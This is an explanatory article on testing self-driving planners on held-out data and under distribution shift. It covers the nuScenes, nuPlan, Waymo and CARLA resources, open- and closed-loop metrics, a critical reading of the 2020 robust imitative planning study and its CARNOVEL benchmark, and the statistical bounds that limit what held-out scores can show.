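# Testing self-driving planners on held-out data and under distribution shift

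## What a held-out score measures and what distribution shift means

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Researchers usually train planners on recordings of human driving and then score them on held-out recordings, which come from the same collection but were not used in training. A good score is evidence that the planner will cope with more driving of the same kind. Cars also meet roads, crowds and traffic rules that the recordings lack, and a planner's own mistakes can put the car in positions that no human driver in the recordings was ever in. Distribution shift is the machine-learning term for such a difference between the situations in training and those in testing or use.

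### What a planner does and how it learns

Most self-driving systems divide the work between perception, planning and control, as Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues noted in *CARLA* (2017). Perception software turns camera and laser data into a description of nearby lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. The planner takes in that description, usually with a map, the state of the traffic lights and a route to follow. It outputs a path, a list of positions and headings for set moments in the near future. A controller then steers, accelerates and brakes to keep the car on the path.

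A programmer can write a planner by hand as a set of simple rules, such as keeping the car on the centre line of its lane and setting its speed by the gap to the vehicle in front. Imitation learning instead trains a planner to reproduce recorded expert driving. In the version described in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020), the data are pairs (x, y), where x is the sensor readings and y is the path the expert then took. A model q(y | x) gives every possible path a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the average of log q(y | x) over the recorded pairs, so that the model gives high probability to the paths the experts took.

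The attraction is that nobody has to write down what good driving is. The drawback is that the planner's only guidance is what experts did in the situations they happened to be in. (Reinforcement learning, the main alternative among learned planners, has the planner practise in a simulator and rewards it for safe progress.)

### The recordings and the simulator

Four public resources recur in this research.

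nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, in which annotators drew 3D boxes around objects of 23 classes, as Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020) reported in *nuScenes*. Planning was never one of its official tasks, but Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, describe it as a default dataset for tests that compare a planned path with the recorded one.

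nuPlan comes from the same company, the robotaxi developer Motional, and contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, according to Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*. It includes a simulator in which the car carries out the planner's decisions, and labels that sort the driving into 73 types of scenario.

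*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 100,000 scenes from six US cities, each 20 seconds long. The researchers chose these scenes from a much larger set of driving data because road users interact in them. Waymo built the dataset for motion forecasting, which is predicting where other road users will go, and planners depend on these predictions.

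CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with artificial towns, where the experimenter sets the weather, the traffic and the route. Its first release had two towns, Town 1 for training and Town 2 for testing.

### Training, validation and test parts

Publishers of driving datasets normally divide them into three parts. Researchers fit the planner on the training part, use the validation part to compare versions and decide when to stop training, and keep the test part for a final score. nuScenes has 700 training, 150 validation and 150 test scenes, according to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021); Waymo's division is 70%, 15% and 15%. These are fixed splits, meaning that the publisher chooses them rather than the evaluator.

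Sometimes another research group's split becomes the standard one. The annotations for the nuScenes test scenes are private, so Phan-Minh and colleagues (2019), in *CoverNet*, made a new validation set from some of the training scenes and used the official validation set for testing. This gave them 32,186 observations for training, 8,560 for validation and 9,041 for testing. The public nuScenes software now includes this split, and later prediction studies used it unchanged.

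Testing on such a held-out part is called out-of-sample evaluation. The test scenes are new to the planner but come from the same source, collected in the same way, as the training scenes. Suppose that all these scenes are independent draws from P, the distribution that gives each kind of driving scene its probability. This is the i.i.d. assumption, short for independent and identically distributed. If L is the planner's error on a scene, the test score is the average of L over the n test scenes, and it estimates the expected error on a new scene from P. The estimate gets more precise as n grows, provided nobody has tuned the planner on the test scenes, but it still applies only to scenes drawn from P.

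Publishers have a good reason to aim for the "identically distributed" half of the assumption. Fong and colleagues, who include makers of nuScenes, say that a test set should follow a similar distribution to the training and validation data, because otherwise random fluctuations obscure the ranking of methods on a leaderboard. In the nuScenes prediction split, Boston accounts for 61% of the training observations and 57% of the validation observations, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025). This design is sensible for comparing two planners, but it means that the publisher has tried to remove any shift from the supplied test part.

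It is harder to make the test data independent of the training data. Two frames half a second apart show nearly the same street, which is why *Towards classification-based representation learning for place recognition on LiDAR scans* (2025) keeps all the frames of a scene in the same part of the split. Whole scenes can also be related. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes, for example, come from only 83 drives. If scenes from one drive appear in both the training and test sets, a test scene may share its streets, weather and traffic with a training scene, which would inflate the planner's score.

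Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) present *Shift & Drift*, a planning benchmark built largely at Mercedes-Benz. They argue that most planner tests assume training and test data are drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.), and can therefore fail to detect that a planner has memorised features of particular maps.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

Suppose the car will drive in scenes from another distribution, Q. How well the planner's score under P predicts its performance there depends on how Q differs from P.

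The mildest distribution shift changes only how often each kind of scene occurs. nuPlan's recordings include pedestrians and cyclists, but the scenes from German cities and San Francisco that Canevaro and colleagues converted for the nuPlan simulator have far more of them. Suppose a planner fails in 1% of quiet scenes and 20% of crowded ones (invented figures). If 5% of the test scenes are crowded, it fails in just under 2% overall. In a district where half the scenes are crowded, it fails in 10.5%, even though it behaves the same way in each kind of scene. An evaluator who had scored the two kinds separately could have calculated the new failure rate from the old test data and the new share of crowded scenes.

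Reweighting is impossible for situations outside the support of P, which is the set of situations that have a non-zero chance of appearing under P. Filos and colleagues trained planners on CARLA's Town 1, where the cars met no roundabouts, then tested them on roundabouts. Held-out drives from Town 1 have no roundabouts either, so there is nothing to reweight. In practice, the line between a new situation and a familiar one in a new proportion is blurred. A crowd ten times denser than any in the recordings is arguably a new situation.

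A shift can also change the right response to a situation without changing the situation itself. When Motional (2021) announced nuPlan, it pointed out that each area has its own rules of the road. Singapore drives on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, while in Boston it stays next to the kerb. In the notation above, the correct y for a given x has changed. A planner tested on held-out Boston data would get full marks for a habit that is dangerous in Singapore. The example fits less cleanly if the planner's input includes a map that marks the direction of every lane, because a Singapore street is then a different x from a Boston one. Local customs fit better because they need not appear on any map. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention, for example, Pittsburgh's conventions about precedence at left turns.

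State-distribution shift differs from the other kinds because the planner causes it. It can happen even when the city, the traffic and the rules are the same as in training. A small steering error can leave the car half a metre off the line an expert would have held. The recordings contain few or no examples of what to do from there, so the next plan is likely to be worse and the errors can compound.

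Moving a planner to a new city tends to combine several kinds of distribution shift. A planner that goes from Las Vegas to Munich encounters new road layouts, more cyclists and different driving habits at once, and we cannot tell from a drop in its score alone which of them caused it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the evaluator gives the planner a recorded scene and measures how far its proposed path lies from the one the human driver took. The planner never controls the car, so the next scene starts on the human's path regardless of what the planner proposed.

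The usual measures are distances. Write d(t) for the distance in metres between the planned and the recorded position at step t, with steps running from 1 to T. Then:

- average displacement error (ADE) = (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T)) / T
- final displacement error (FDE) = d(T)

Suppose the human drove straight through the points (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), where the coordinates are metres forward and metres to the left. A planner proposes (10, 0), (20, 1) and (27, 4). Its distances from the human path are 0, 1 and 5 metres, where the last is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ADE is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 metres and the FDE is 5 metres.

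Another planner might propose (10, 0), (19, 0) and (25, 0). The distances are again 0, 1 and 5, so both errors are the same as before. But this planner only slows down, while the earlier one swings four metres to the left, which on an ordinary two-lane road in Boston would take the car into oncoming traffic. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) judged in *nuPlan* that open-loop tests with distance measures are unsuitable for assessing long-term planning.

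Prediction benchmarks often make the measure even more lenient by letting a model propose several paths and scoring only the one closest to the actual path. These scores are called minADE and minFDE. Filos and colleagues cared most about the single-path score because a car can drive only one path.

A more serious problem is that a planner can score well in open-loop tests without any information about its surroundings. Fong and colleagues recount how a method that used only the car's own past and present motion got the best open-loop planning results on nuScenes, ahead of methods with cameras, lidar or maps. This is possible because a car mostly continues its current motion over the three seconds tested.

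In a closed-loop test, the controller moves the simulated car along the planned path, the simulator updates the scene, and the planner plans again from wherever the car ends up. State-distribution shift can appear only in this kind of test.

nuPlan's closed-loop score starts from a weighted average of four marks: time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The simulator then multiplies this by further marks for at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress at all, any of which can take the score to zero. A run with a progress mark of 0.8 and full marks elsewhere scores 15/16, about 0.94. A collision that earns a collision mark of 0.5 would cut that to 0.47. Researchers commonly quote the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

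Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, which learns by imitation, with a rule-based planner built on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. In nuPlan's open-loop test, which converts distance and heading errors into a score from 0 to 1, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 and the rule-based planner 0.30. In closed-loop tests, UrbanDriver scored lower than the rule-based planner, with 0.68 against 0.73 when other road users replayed their recorded movements and 0.67 against 0.76 when the other vehicles reacted. The paper acknowledges that the reactive test may favour the rule-based planner because the reactive vehicles use a similar formula, but this concern doesn't apply to replayed traffic. Replay has its own weakness, since recorded cars carry on as if the simulated car had never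 left the human driver's path.

Whether a test is open-loop or closed-loop is a separate matter from whether its scenes are new in kind. The first CARLA experiments show the difference well, because all of them were closed-loop. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested each system in Town 1 with start and goal points that it had not had in training, which is out-of-sample evaluation. They also tested it in Town 2 and in weather absent from training, which are shifts that they chose and could name. (New weather turned out to be easier than a new town.)

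An evaluator who uses a fixed split cannot choose which scenes go into the training and test parts. Filos and colleagues, who introduced this form of the distinction between held-out testing and distribution shift, wrote that without control over the split in their nuScenes experiment they could "only test out-of-sample performance". Most published planner scores also come from splits that someone else supplied, so a good score leaves open how the planner would behave in other kinds of scenes.

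## The 2020 study that ran both kinds of test

Filos and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, presented robust imitative planning (RIP) at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. They designed the planner to notice when a scene is unfamiliar and still drive through it safely. They tested it on recorded driving from nuScenes, using a split that other researchers had made, and on simulator tasks they built around kinds of road that the training data lacked. They argued that only the simulator tasks could show how a planner copes with distribution shift.

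### How robust imitative planning works

RIP starts from the imitation model q(y | x) described in the previous section, which builds a path y one position at a time. At each step, the model predicts a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for the next position, given the sensor readings and the positions so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole path. Each step's distribution has a single peak, but a small move to the left makes further moves left more likely, so the model can still represent a junction where experts go either way.

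Three of the same researchers had earlier built the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), which trains one such model and picks a path that is likely under it and ends near the goal. This works less well in unfamiliar scenes because training determines the probabilities only where there are data. Two models that give the same probabilities on every street in the training town may give completely different ones at a roundabout.

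RIP makes use of this disagreement. Filos and colleagues trained an ensemble, which is a set of copies of the same model, each with its own random starting parameters and its own random resample of the demonstrations. (The usage example in OATomobile, the code library they released, loads four copies.) Each copy k gives a plan y a log-likelihood, log q_k(y | x), and the warning signal is the variance of these numbers across the copies:

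u(y) = Var_k [ log q_k(y | x) ]

A low variance means that the copies give similar estimates of how closely the plan resembles expert driving. A high variance suggests that the scene is unlike the training data. But the copies can all be wrong together if they learned the same mistake from the same recordings, in which case the variance stays low and gives no warning.

To choose a plan, RIP combines the copies' log-likelihoods into one number, adds a term that grows as the end of the plan gets closer to the goal, and takes the plan with the highest total. Filos and colleagues tried two ways of combining the log-likelihoods. The worst-case rule uses the lowest one, so a single very low value is enough to get a plan rejected. The averaging rule uses the mean.

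Filos and colleagues illustrated this with three models and three plans at a roundabout. Plans 1 and 2 would end in disaster, and plan 3 is safe. The last three rows below are calculated from the formulas, with natural logarithms and without the goal term.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under model 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood under model 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
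| Likelihood under model 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean log-likelihood | −1.11 | −1.61 | −0.97 |
| Variance of log-likelihood | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

A planner with only model 1 would choose plan 1, and one with only model 2 would choose plan 2. Both of RIP's rules choose plan 3, which also has the lowest variance. An optimistic rule that used each plan's highest likelihood would rank plans 1 and 3 equally. Filos and colleagues tested this rule as a baseline.

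The two RIP rules can select different plans. Suppose that one plan has likelihoods of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 under the three models and another has 0.2 under all of them (invented figures). The averaging rule selects the first plan, because the product of its likelihoods is 0.018, compared with 0.008 for the second. The worst-case rule selects the second, because its lowest likelihood is 0.2, compared with 0.05 for the first.

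There are infinitely many paths to compare, so RIP starts with a random one and improves it in small steps, following the gradient of the total score. Filos and colleagues also tried a shortcut, choosing from 64 typical paths obtained by clustering the expert's paths. The shortcut was 20 times faster and performed no worse in familiar scenes, but it performed noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. They give no figures for this comparison. Still, it's a good example of what a held-out test can miss, since an engineer who tested only on familiar scenes would have adopted the shortcut for its speed without seeing the drop in performance.

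### The nuScenes test

For nuScenes, Filos and colleagues used the split from *CoverNet*, which has Boston and Singapore driving in both the training and the test part. They tested on 2,073 scenes from Boston and 1,189 from Singapore. A "scene" here must mean a single moment from which the planner proposes a path, because nuScenes has only 1,000 20-second scenes. The total of 3,262 is well short of the 9,041 test observations in the *CoverNet* split, and Filos and colleagues don't explain the difference. The test was open-loop and supplied no goals, so RIP ranked paths by log-likelihood alone.

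The errors below are in metres, for a single proposed path.

| Method | Boston ADE | Boston FDE | Singapore ADE | Singapore FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverNet | 3.87 | 9.26 | 3.87 | 9.26 |
| DIM (one model) | 3.64 | 8.22 | 3.82 | 8.91 |
| RIP, best-case rule | 3.53 | 7.92 | 3.57 | 8.39 |
| RIP, averaging rule | 3.39 | 7.62 | 3.48 | 8.19 |
| RIP, worst-case rule | 3.29 | 7.45 | 3.43 | 8.09 |

CoverNet has the same errors in both cities because Filos and colleagues copied its published results, which evidently don't separate Boston from Singapore. They also copied the results for two other earlier methods, whose average errors were 3.89 and 4.13 metres. DIM is a better comparison, since they ran it themselves. The worst-case rule cut DIM's average error by about 10% in each city. The best-case rule also produced part of this gain, so caution about uncertain plans can't account for all of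 it.

Filos and colleagues treated the nuScenes results only as out-of-sample results because, without control over the split, they could not "guarantee that the evaluation is under distribution shifts". They therefore said they could not use nuScenes to determine whether RIP recognises unfamiliar scenes. In their conclusion, however, they cite nuScenes alongside the simulator as evidence that RIP can detect and recover from distribution shifts, which, by their own reasoning, the nuScenes result can't support.

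Filos and colleagues said only that they didn't know whether their test set differed from the training set in any way that mattered, and that they couldn't make it differ. Public data can still be used to test shift. They could in principle have trained on Boston and tested on Singapore, because the annotations for both were public. But to compare their results with earlier methods, they would have had to retrain those methods, because the scores they had copied apply only to the *CoverNet* split. *ControlledShifts* (2026) creates its tests in this way, by re-splitting existing data.

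A publisher can also build a shift into the split it supplies, as *Shifts* (2021) did with a public dataset for predicting vehicle motion. Its training recordings come from Moscow in dry weather. Some of its validation and test parts match those conditions, while others come from different places and include rain or snow. According to *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which uses two relatives of RIP as baselines on this data, the shifted test part includes Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. Researchers who use the dataset control the split no more than Filos and colleagues did with nuScenes, but they can still measure shift because the publisher deliberately chose and documented the differences.

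So an evaluator can test a planner under distribution shift by controlling the split, or by using test scenes that someone else chose. Either way, the evaluator needs to know how the test scenes differ from the training scenes.

### The CARNOVEL simulator tasks

In 2020, Filos and colleagues knew of no benchmark that tested whether a planner controlling the car could detect unfamiliar scenes and adapt to them, so they made one, CARNOVEL, from 27 driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. Six years later, Canevaro and colleagues still described the generalisation of planners to new road layouts as under-explored.

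Every planner learned from demonstrations by CARLA's built-in autopilot in Town 1. The test tasks were seven turns that are not right angles, four hills, five roundabouts and eleven routes through a busy town. The demonstrations contained no roundabouts, hills or non-right-angle turns. It is less clear how the busy town differs from the demonstrations, because its name suggests heavier traffic but the paper doesn't say how much heavier.

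All the tests were closed-loop. Each task had a fixed start and destination, and Filos and colleagues ran it ten times, randomly varying the simulator's starting state. A run counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

Filos and colleagues compared RIP with DIM and two other imitation methods. Conditional imitation learning (CIL) predicts driving from sensor data and a command such as "turn left". Learning by Cheating (LbC) trains a teacher that can read the exact state of the simulator, then trains a camera-only planner to copy the teacher. They tested both the LbC planner and its teacher. The table gives success rates in percent, with the ± figures from the paper.

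| Method | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 65.7 ± 7.4 | 5.5 ± 6.4 | 60.0 ± 29.3 | 20.0 ± 0.0 |
| LbC | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 20.0 ± 13.5 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 8.0 ± 11.0 |
| LbC teacher | 2.9 ± 6.4 | 65.5 ± 7.6 | 5.0 ± 11.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| DIM | 74.3 ± 11.3 | 47.1 ± 14.5 | 70.0 ± 10.5 | 20.0 ± 9.4 |
| RIP, best-case rule | 68.6 ± 9.0 | 50.9 ± 20.6 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 9.7 |
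| RIP, averaging rule | 84.3 ± 14.2 | 64.5 ± 23.3 | 97.5 ± 7.9 | 38.0 ± 6.3 |
| RIP, worst-case rule | 87.1 ± 14.2 | 62.7 ± 5.2 | 87.5 ± 13.2 | 42.0 ± 6.3 |

RIP had the best results on turns, hills and roundabouts, but in the busy town the LbC teacher scored about one point higher. The abstract's claim that RIP can "outperform all the baselines" is therefore not quite right, though the result counts little against RIP because the teacher has information that no real car would have. Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, reported better results on CARNOVEL with their own method and criticised RIP for ignoring moving obstacles. If they are right, this weakness should matter most in the busy town.

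RIP compares less favourably on infractions per kilometre. On roundabouts, its worst-case rule had a rate of 4.32 and LbC had 3.70, although LbC completed only 8% of its runs. Success is the more useful measure here because a planner can have a fairly low infraction rate and still almost never finish a route cleanly. The published infraction figures also need some care, since CIL's rate on roundabouts is 4.60 in the main table and 3.60 in the appendix.

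RIP did best with the averaging rule, completing 97.5% of the hill runs, but it still had 0.26 infractions per kilometre, or about one every four kilometres. Filos and colleagues wrote in a blog post that this was "still far from driving safely".

On roundabouts, the worst-case rule succeeded in 42% of runs and the best-case rule in 6%. However, in the code sample in the same post, the line labelled "worst case" takes the minimum of the negated scores, which selects the most favourable model instead of the least favourable. The sample is a sketch that leaves out the gradient step, so the error may appear only in the post. If the experiments used the same line, the worst-case and best-case labels in the results are swapped. The averaging rule would be unaffected, and it also beat DIM in all four groups.

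### What the comparison with earlier scores can show

Filos and colleagues argued for CARNOVEL by comparing results on two tests. They reported that LbC and DIM succeed almost 100% of the time when trained in Town 1 and tested in Town 2, but score "almost 0%" on roundabouts. Their own table lists roundabout success rates of 8% for LbC and 20% for DIM. The drop is still steep, but RIP's 42% is about double DIM's rate, not an improvement from almost zero.

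The near-100% scores aren't in-distribution scores either, because Town 2 differs from the training town, though perhaps only mildly. Filos and colleagues argued, however, that CARLA's existing tests don't assess robustness to shift at all, since developers may train on the same traffic scenarios that they test on. Their contrast is better described as two planners handling new streets well but failing when the streets contained a new kind of junction. The training data contained no roundabouts, and practice on ordinary junctions didn't prepare the planners for them.

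The two tests also have different criteria for success. In the standard CARLA test, a car can hit something and still succeed, as long as it doesn't then run out of time (*Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2019). In CARNOVEL, any infraction makes the run a failure. This stricter rule could account for some of the drop from nearly 100%.

To get an in-distribution score comparable with the CARNOVEL results, Filos and colleagues could have run every planner on unused routes in Town 1, with the same training data and definition of success. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports such a test. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) lists LbC at 100% on all four tasks of the original CARLA benchmark in Town 1, and CIL at between 83% and 98%. These scores show that both methods can drive well in the training town, but they don't come from the planners that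 Filos and colleagues tested.

Some of the CARNOVEL failures look too severe for road shape alone to explain. The LbC teacher succeeded in 5% of the hill runs, while the camera-based planner that learns by copying such a teacher succeeded in 50%. It seems odd that a hill should be so much harder for the planner with perfect information, and a problem with how the teacher ran in this setup is at least as plausible. The training data are another possible cause. The autopilot drove without any added disturbance to its steering or pedals, so the demonstrations would contain few recoveries, and state-distribution shift could take a planner off the road even in Town 1. Without a Town 1 score, we can't tell how much of each failure is due to the new road, so we can't calculate the generalization gap, the drop in points between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Later simulator benchmarks allow this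 comparison by pairing each new scene with a matching familiar one.

### How much the error figures allow for

Many of the ± figures are large enough to make the differences between planners look doubtful. Filos and colleagues label them as standard errors, but they appear to be standard deviations across repeated passes through the same scenes. If the worst-case rule made ten passes through the five roundabouts, completing two of them on nine passes and three on the other, it would score 40% nine times and 60% once. Those scores have a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 6.32, exactly as published. Similarly, nine perfect passes over the four hills and one pass with a single failure give the averaging rule's 97.5 ± 7.9. The LbC figures fit the same pattern, but with five passes instead of the stated ten.

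A standard deviation measures how much single passes vary. The standard error of a mean over ten passes is about a third as large. If this reconstruction is right, the paper's results are less noisy than they look, and RIP's lead over DIM on these particular roundabouts is unlikely to be luck.

Drawing conclusions about roundabouts in general is much harder. CIL's 20.0 ± 0.0 means that it completed one of the five roundabouts on every pass, presumably the same one each time. DIM usually completed one and RIP usually completed two, so the 22-point gap between them represents roughly one extra roundabout. Running the same five another hundred times would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show how the planners handle other roundabouts.

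### Detection, recovery and adaptation

Success rates don't show whether a planner recognised that a scene was unfamiliar. Filos and colleagues therefore proposed three more scores, called detection, recovery and adaptation.

The detection score is the correlation between a planner's uncertainty and its infractions. To test it, the researchers collected, for each method, 50 scenes in which the car crashed and looked at the uncertainty four seconds beforehand, a window they took from research on how quickly drivers brake. RIP's variance was a useful warning. DIM has only one model, so it has no variance, and its substitute signal (the negative log-likelihood of its plan) didn't work.

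A warning four seconds before a crash would be valuable, but the experiment doesn't quite test whether the planner can detect distribution shift. Every CARNOVEL task is meant to be unfamiliar, so it tests whether the planner can predict which unfamiliar scenes will end in a crash, not whether it can tell them from ordinary streets in Town 1. The description also mentions no crash-free driving for comparison, so we don't know how often the planner would raise a false alarm. A car that kept handing control back to its driver in normal traffic would be of little use.

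Recovery is the percentage of manoeuvres a planner completes in new scenes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail. Filos and colleagues said that RIP scored higher than the baselines but gave no separate figure for recovery. The score depends on the choice of baselines, since weaker ones leave more failures to recover from. CIL, which has no measure of its own uncertainty, completed 66% of the abnormal turns, while LbC completed none. Compared with LbC alone, CIL would therefore get a high recovery score without recognising anything as new. Filos and colleagues expected a planner that doesn't recognise novelty to score zero.

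The adaptation score measures how much a planner's success improves as it receives demonstrations during the test. AdaRIP, a version of RIP built for this purpose, requests a demonstration when the variance of its chosen plan passes a threshold. The threshold was set on validation data to keep missed warnings at a chosen rate. In CARNOVEL, CARLA's autopilot supplied the path to follow, and AdaRIP then updated its models with the new example. AdaRIP was tested with up to three demonstrations on four tasks where RIP had done worst, one from each group, and success rates rose on all four.

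They acknowledged that AdaRIP can forget old skills as it learns new ones and may need many examples. Its score is also limited because it measures something different from the rest of CARNOVEL. Once AdaRIP has learned from the autopilot's drive through a roundabout, that roundabout is part of its training data. The next run shows how quickly the planner learns, but provides little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar junction alone.

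## What theory allows a held-out score to prove

A held-out score comes with a fairly strong mathematical guarantee, as long as the planner's future scenes come from the same distribution P as the test scenes.

### The guarantee for new scenes of the same kind

Give every test scene a loss between 0 for a perfect drive and 1 for a complete failure, so that a closed-loop score of 85 out of 100 is a loss of 0.15. Write R for the planner's expected loss on a new scene from P, and r for its average loss over n test scenes. If the scenes are independent and the developers fixed the planner before looking at them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading average:

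probability that |r − R| ≥ t is at most 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

t = √( ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n )

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced Val14, a nuPlan test set of 1,118 scenes, with up to 100 from each of 14 scenario types. For n = 1,118, t is √(3.69 / 2,236), or 0.041, so the planner's score is within about 4 points of its long-run average on the 0 to 100 scale. For the guarantee to hold for 25 planners at once, the number of teams that entered the 2023 nuPlan challenge, the margin has to grow to 5.6 points.

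The inequality requires no knowledge of how the planner works, and in practice scores can match more closely than it guarantees. The same paper's planner, an early version of which won the challenge, scored almost the same on Val14 as on the official leaderboard. Both tests used the same 14 types of nuPlan scene, so the close scores are good evidence of out-of-sample performance.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Karnchanachari and colleagues extracted nuPlan's scenarios from long recordings, so several test scenes may come from one drive. In an extreme case, if the 1,118 scenes came from 100 drives and all the scenes from a drive got the same score, the test would contain only about 100 independent results, and the margin would be nearly 14 points. Real scenes from one drive are less alike, so the true margin is between that figure and the margin for 1,118 independent scenes.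 An evaluator who knows which drive each scene came from can cautiously use the number of drives as n.

### Two planners that no held-out score can separate

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test result as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. A simple construction shows why the contract can't cover anything else.

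For any planner A, there is a planner B that does exactly what A does in every situation in the support of P and accelerates at full power in every other situation. Every held-out scene comes from the support, so A and B get the same score however many scenes the test has. Suppose that 10% of the scenes in use fall outside the support, and that A fails in 2% of scenes both inside and outside it, while B fails in every scene outside it. A's failure rate in use is then 2%, and B's is 11.8%.

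In a closed-loop test, a planner's own errors can take it outside the support, which might expose B. In theory, an imitation planner's total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive. But a planner's errors can't take it to a roundabout if the test town has none.

B is contrived, but D'Amour and colleagues give a more natural example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early weeks equally well. But in the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% for the first pair and under 5% for the second.

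Both forecasts come from an ordinary model fitted to correct data. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning a training procedure could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting values, determine which one it returns.

### A rare situation that becomes common

A type of scene inside the support can also have almost no effect on a held-out score if it is rare enough in the data. As an invented example, suppose that it makes up 0.1% of the data but 5% of driving in use, and that a planner fails in 80% of these scenes and 2% of all others.

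- Held-out failure rate: 0.001 × 80% + 0.999 × 2% = 2.1%
- Failure rate in use: 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 2% = 5.9%

A random test of 1,118 scenes would contain about one scene of the rare type on average, with a 33% chance of containing none. Even a perfectly accurate held-out score would hardly show how well a planner handles the rare scenes, because a planner that failed in only 2% of them would have a held-out failure rate of 2.0%, less than a tenth of a percentage point better. Shrinking Hoeffding's margin to the size of that difference would take about three million scenes.

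Testing the rare type separately takes far fewer scenes. With 100 scenes of that type, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an 80% failure rate from a 2% one. But the evaluator has to know which type to test. Val14 allows this comparison because it includes up to 100 scenes per type, though it covers only 14 types.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

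Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when it moves from a source domain P to a target domain Q. They proved it for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, with error meaning the share of wrong answers. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound for a classifier h is:

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

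The first term on the right is what a held-out score estimates.

The second term, the divergence d, measures how far the two domains differ in ways that matter to this kind of classifier. For any two classifiers that the training procedure could have produced, we can compare how often they disagree under P with how often they disagree under Q. The divergence is twice the largest possible difference between those two rates across all such pairs. If we treat A and B as classifiers, they never disagree under P but disagree in 10% of scenes under Q, so ½ d is at least 0.10.

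The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single classifier of this kind can achieve. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in the two domains, as with right turns in Boston and Singapore for a planner that has no map.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on P, and their disagreement rate on P is at most the sum of their errors on P. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

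An evaluator with only a fixed split can't calculate the last two terms for a new city. Estimating the divergence requires scenes from both domains, though they don't need labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell source scenes from target scenes, and ½ d is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's two error rates. Finding λ also requires the right answers in the target domain, which for a planner would mean expert driving there. The training and test parts of a fixed split both come from P, so the estimated divergence between them should be close to zero, however much Munich differs from P.

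Even with data from Munich, the bound might be too loose to be useful. If the domain classifier mislabelled only 10% of the scenes from each city, ½ d would be 0.8, and the bound would allow an error rate of over 80%. The bound would also need adapting to planners, which produce paths instead of yes-or-no answers. Ben-David and colleagues note that other measures of loss lead to other forms of the bound.

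### Reweighting the test scenes

If an evaluator knows how often each kind of scene occurs under Q, importance weighting can turn a held-out test into an estimate for Q. Each test scene x gets the weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x), its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. The weighted average of the losses then estimates the expected loss under Q:

expected loss under Q = expected value, under P, of w(x) × L(x)

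In the mixture example, each rare scene gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.001 = 50 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.95. Averaged over many tests, the weighted estimate equals the correct figure of 5.9%, but in any one test of 1,118 scenes it depends heavily on one or two rare scenes. If the test contains one rare scene, the estimate is about 6.4% if the planner fails it and 1.9% if the planner passes. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted loss, so it would be 50 times wider, or about 200 points on a 100-point scale.

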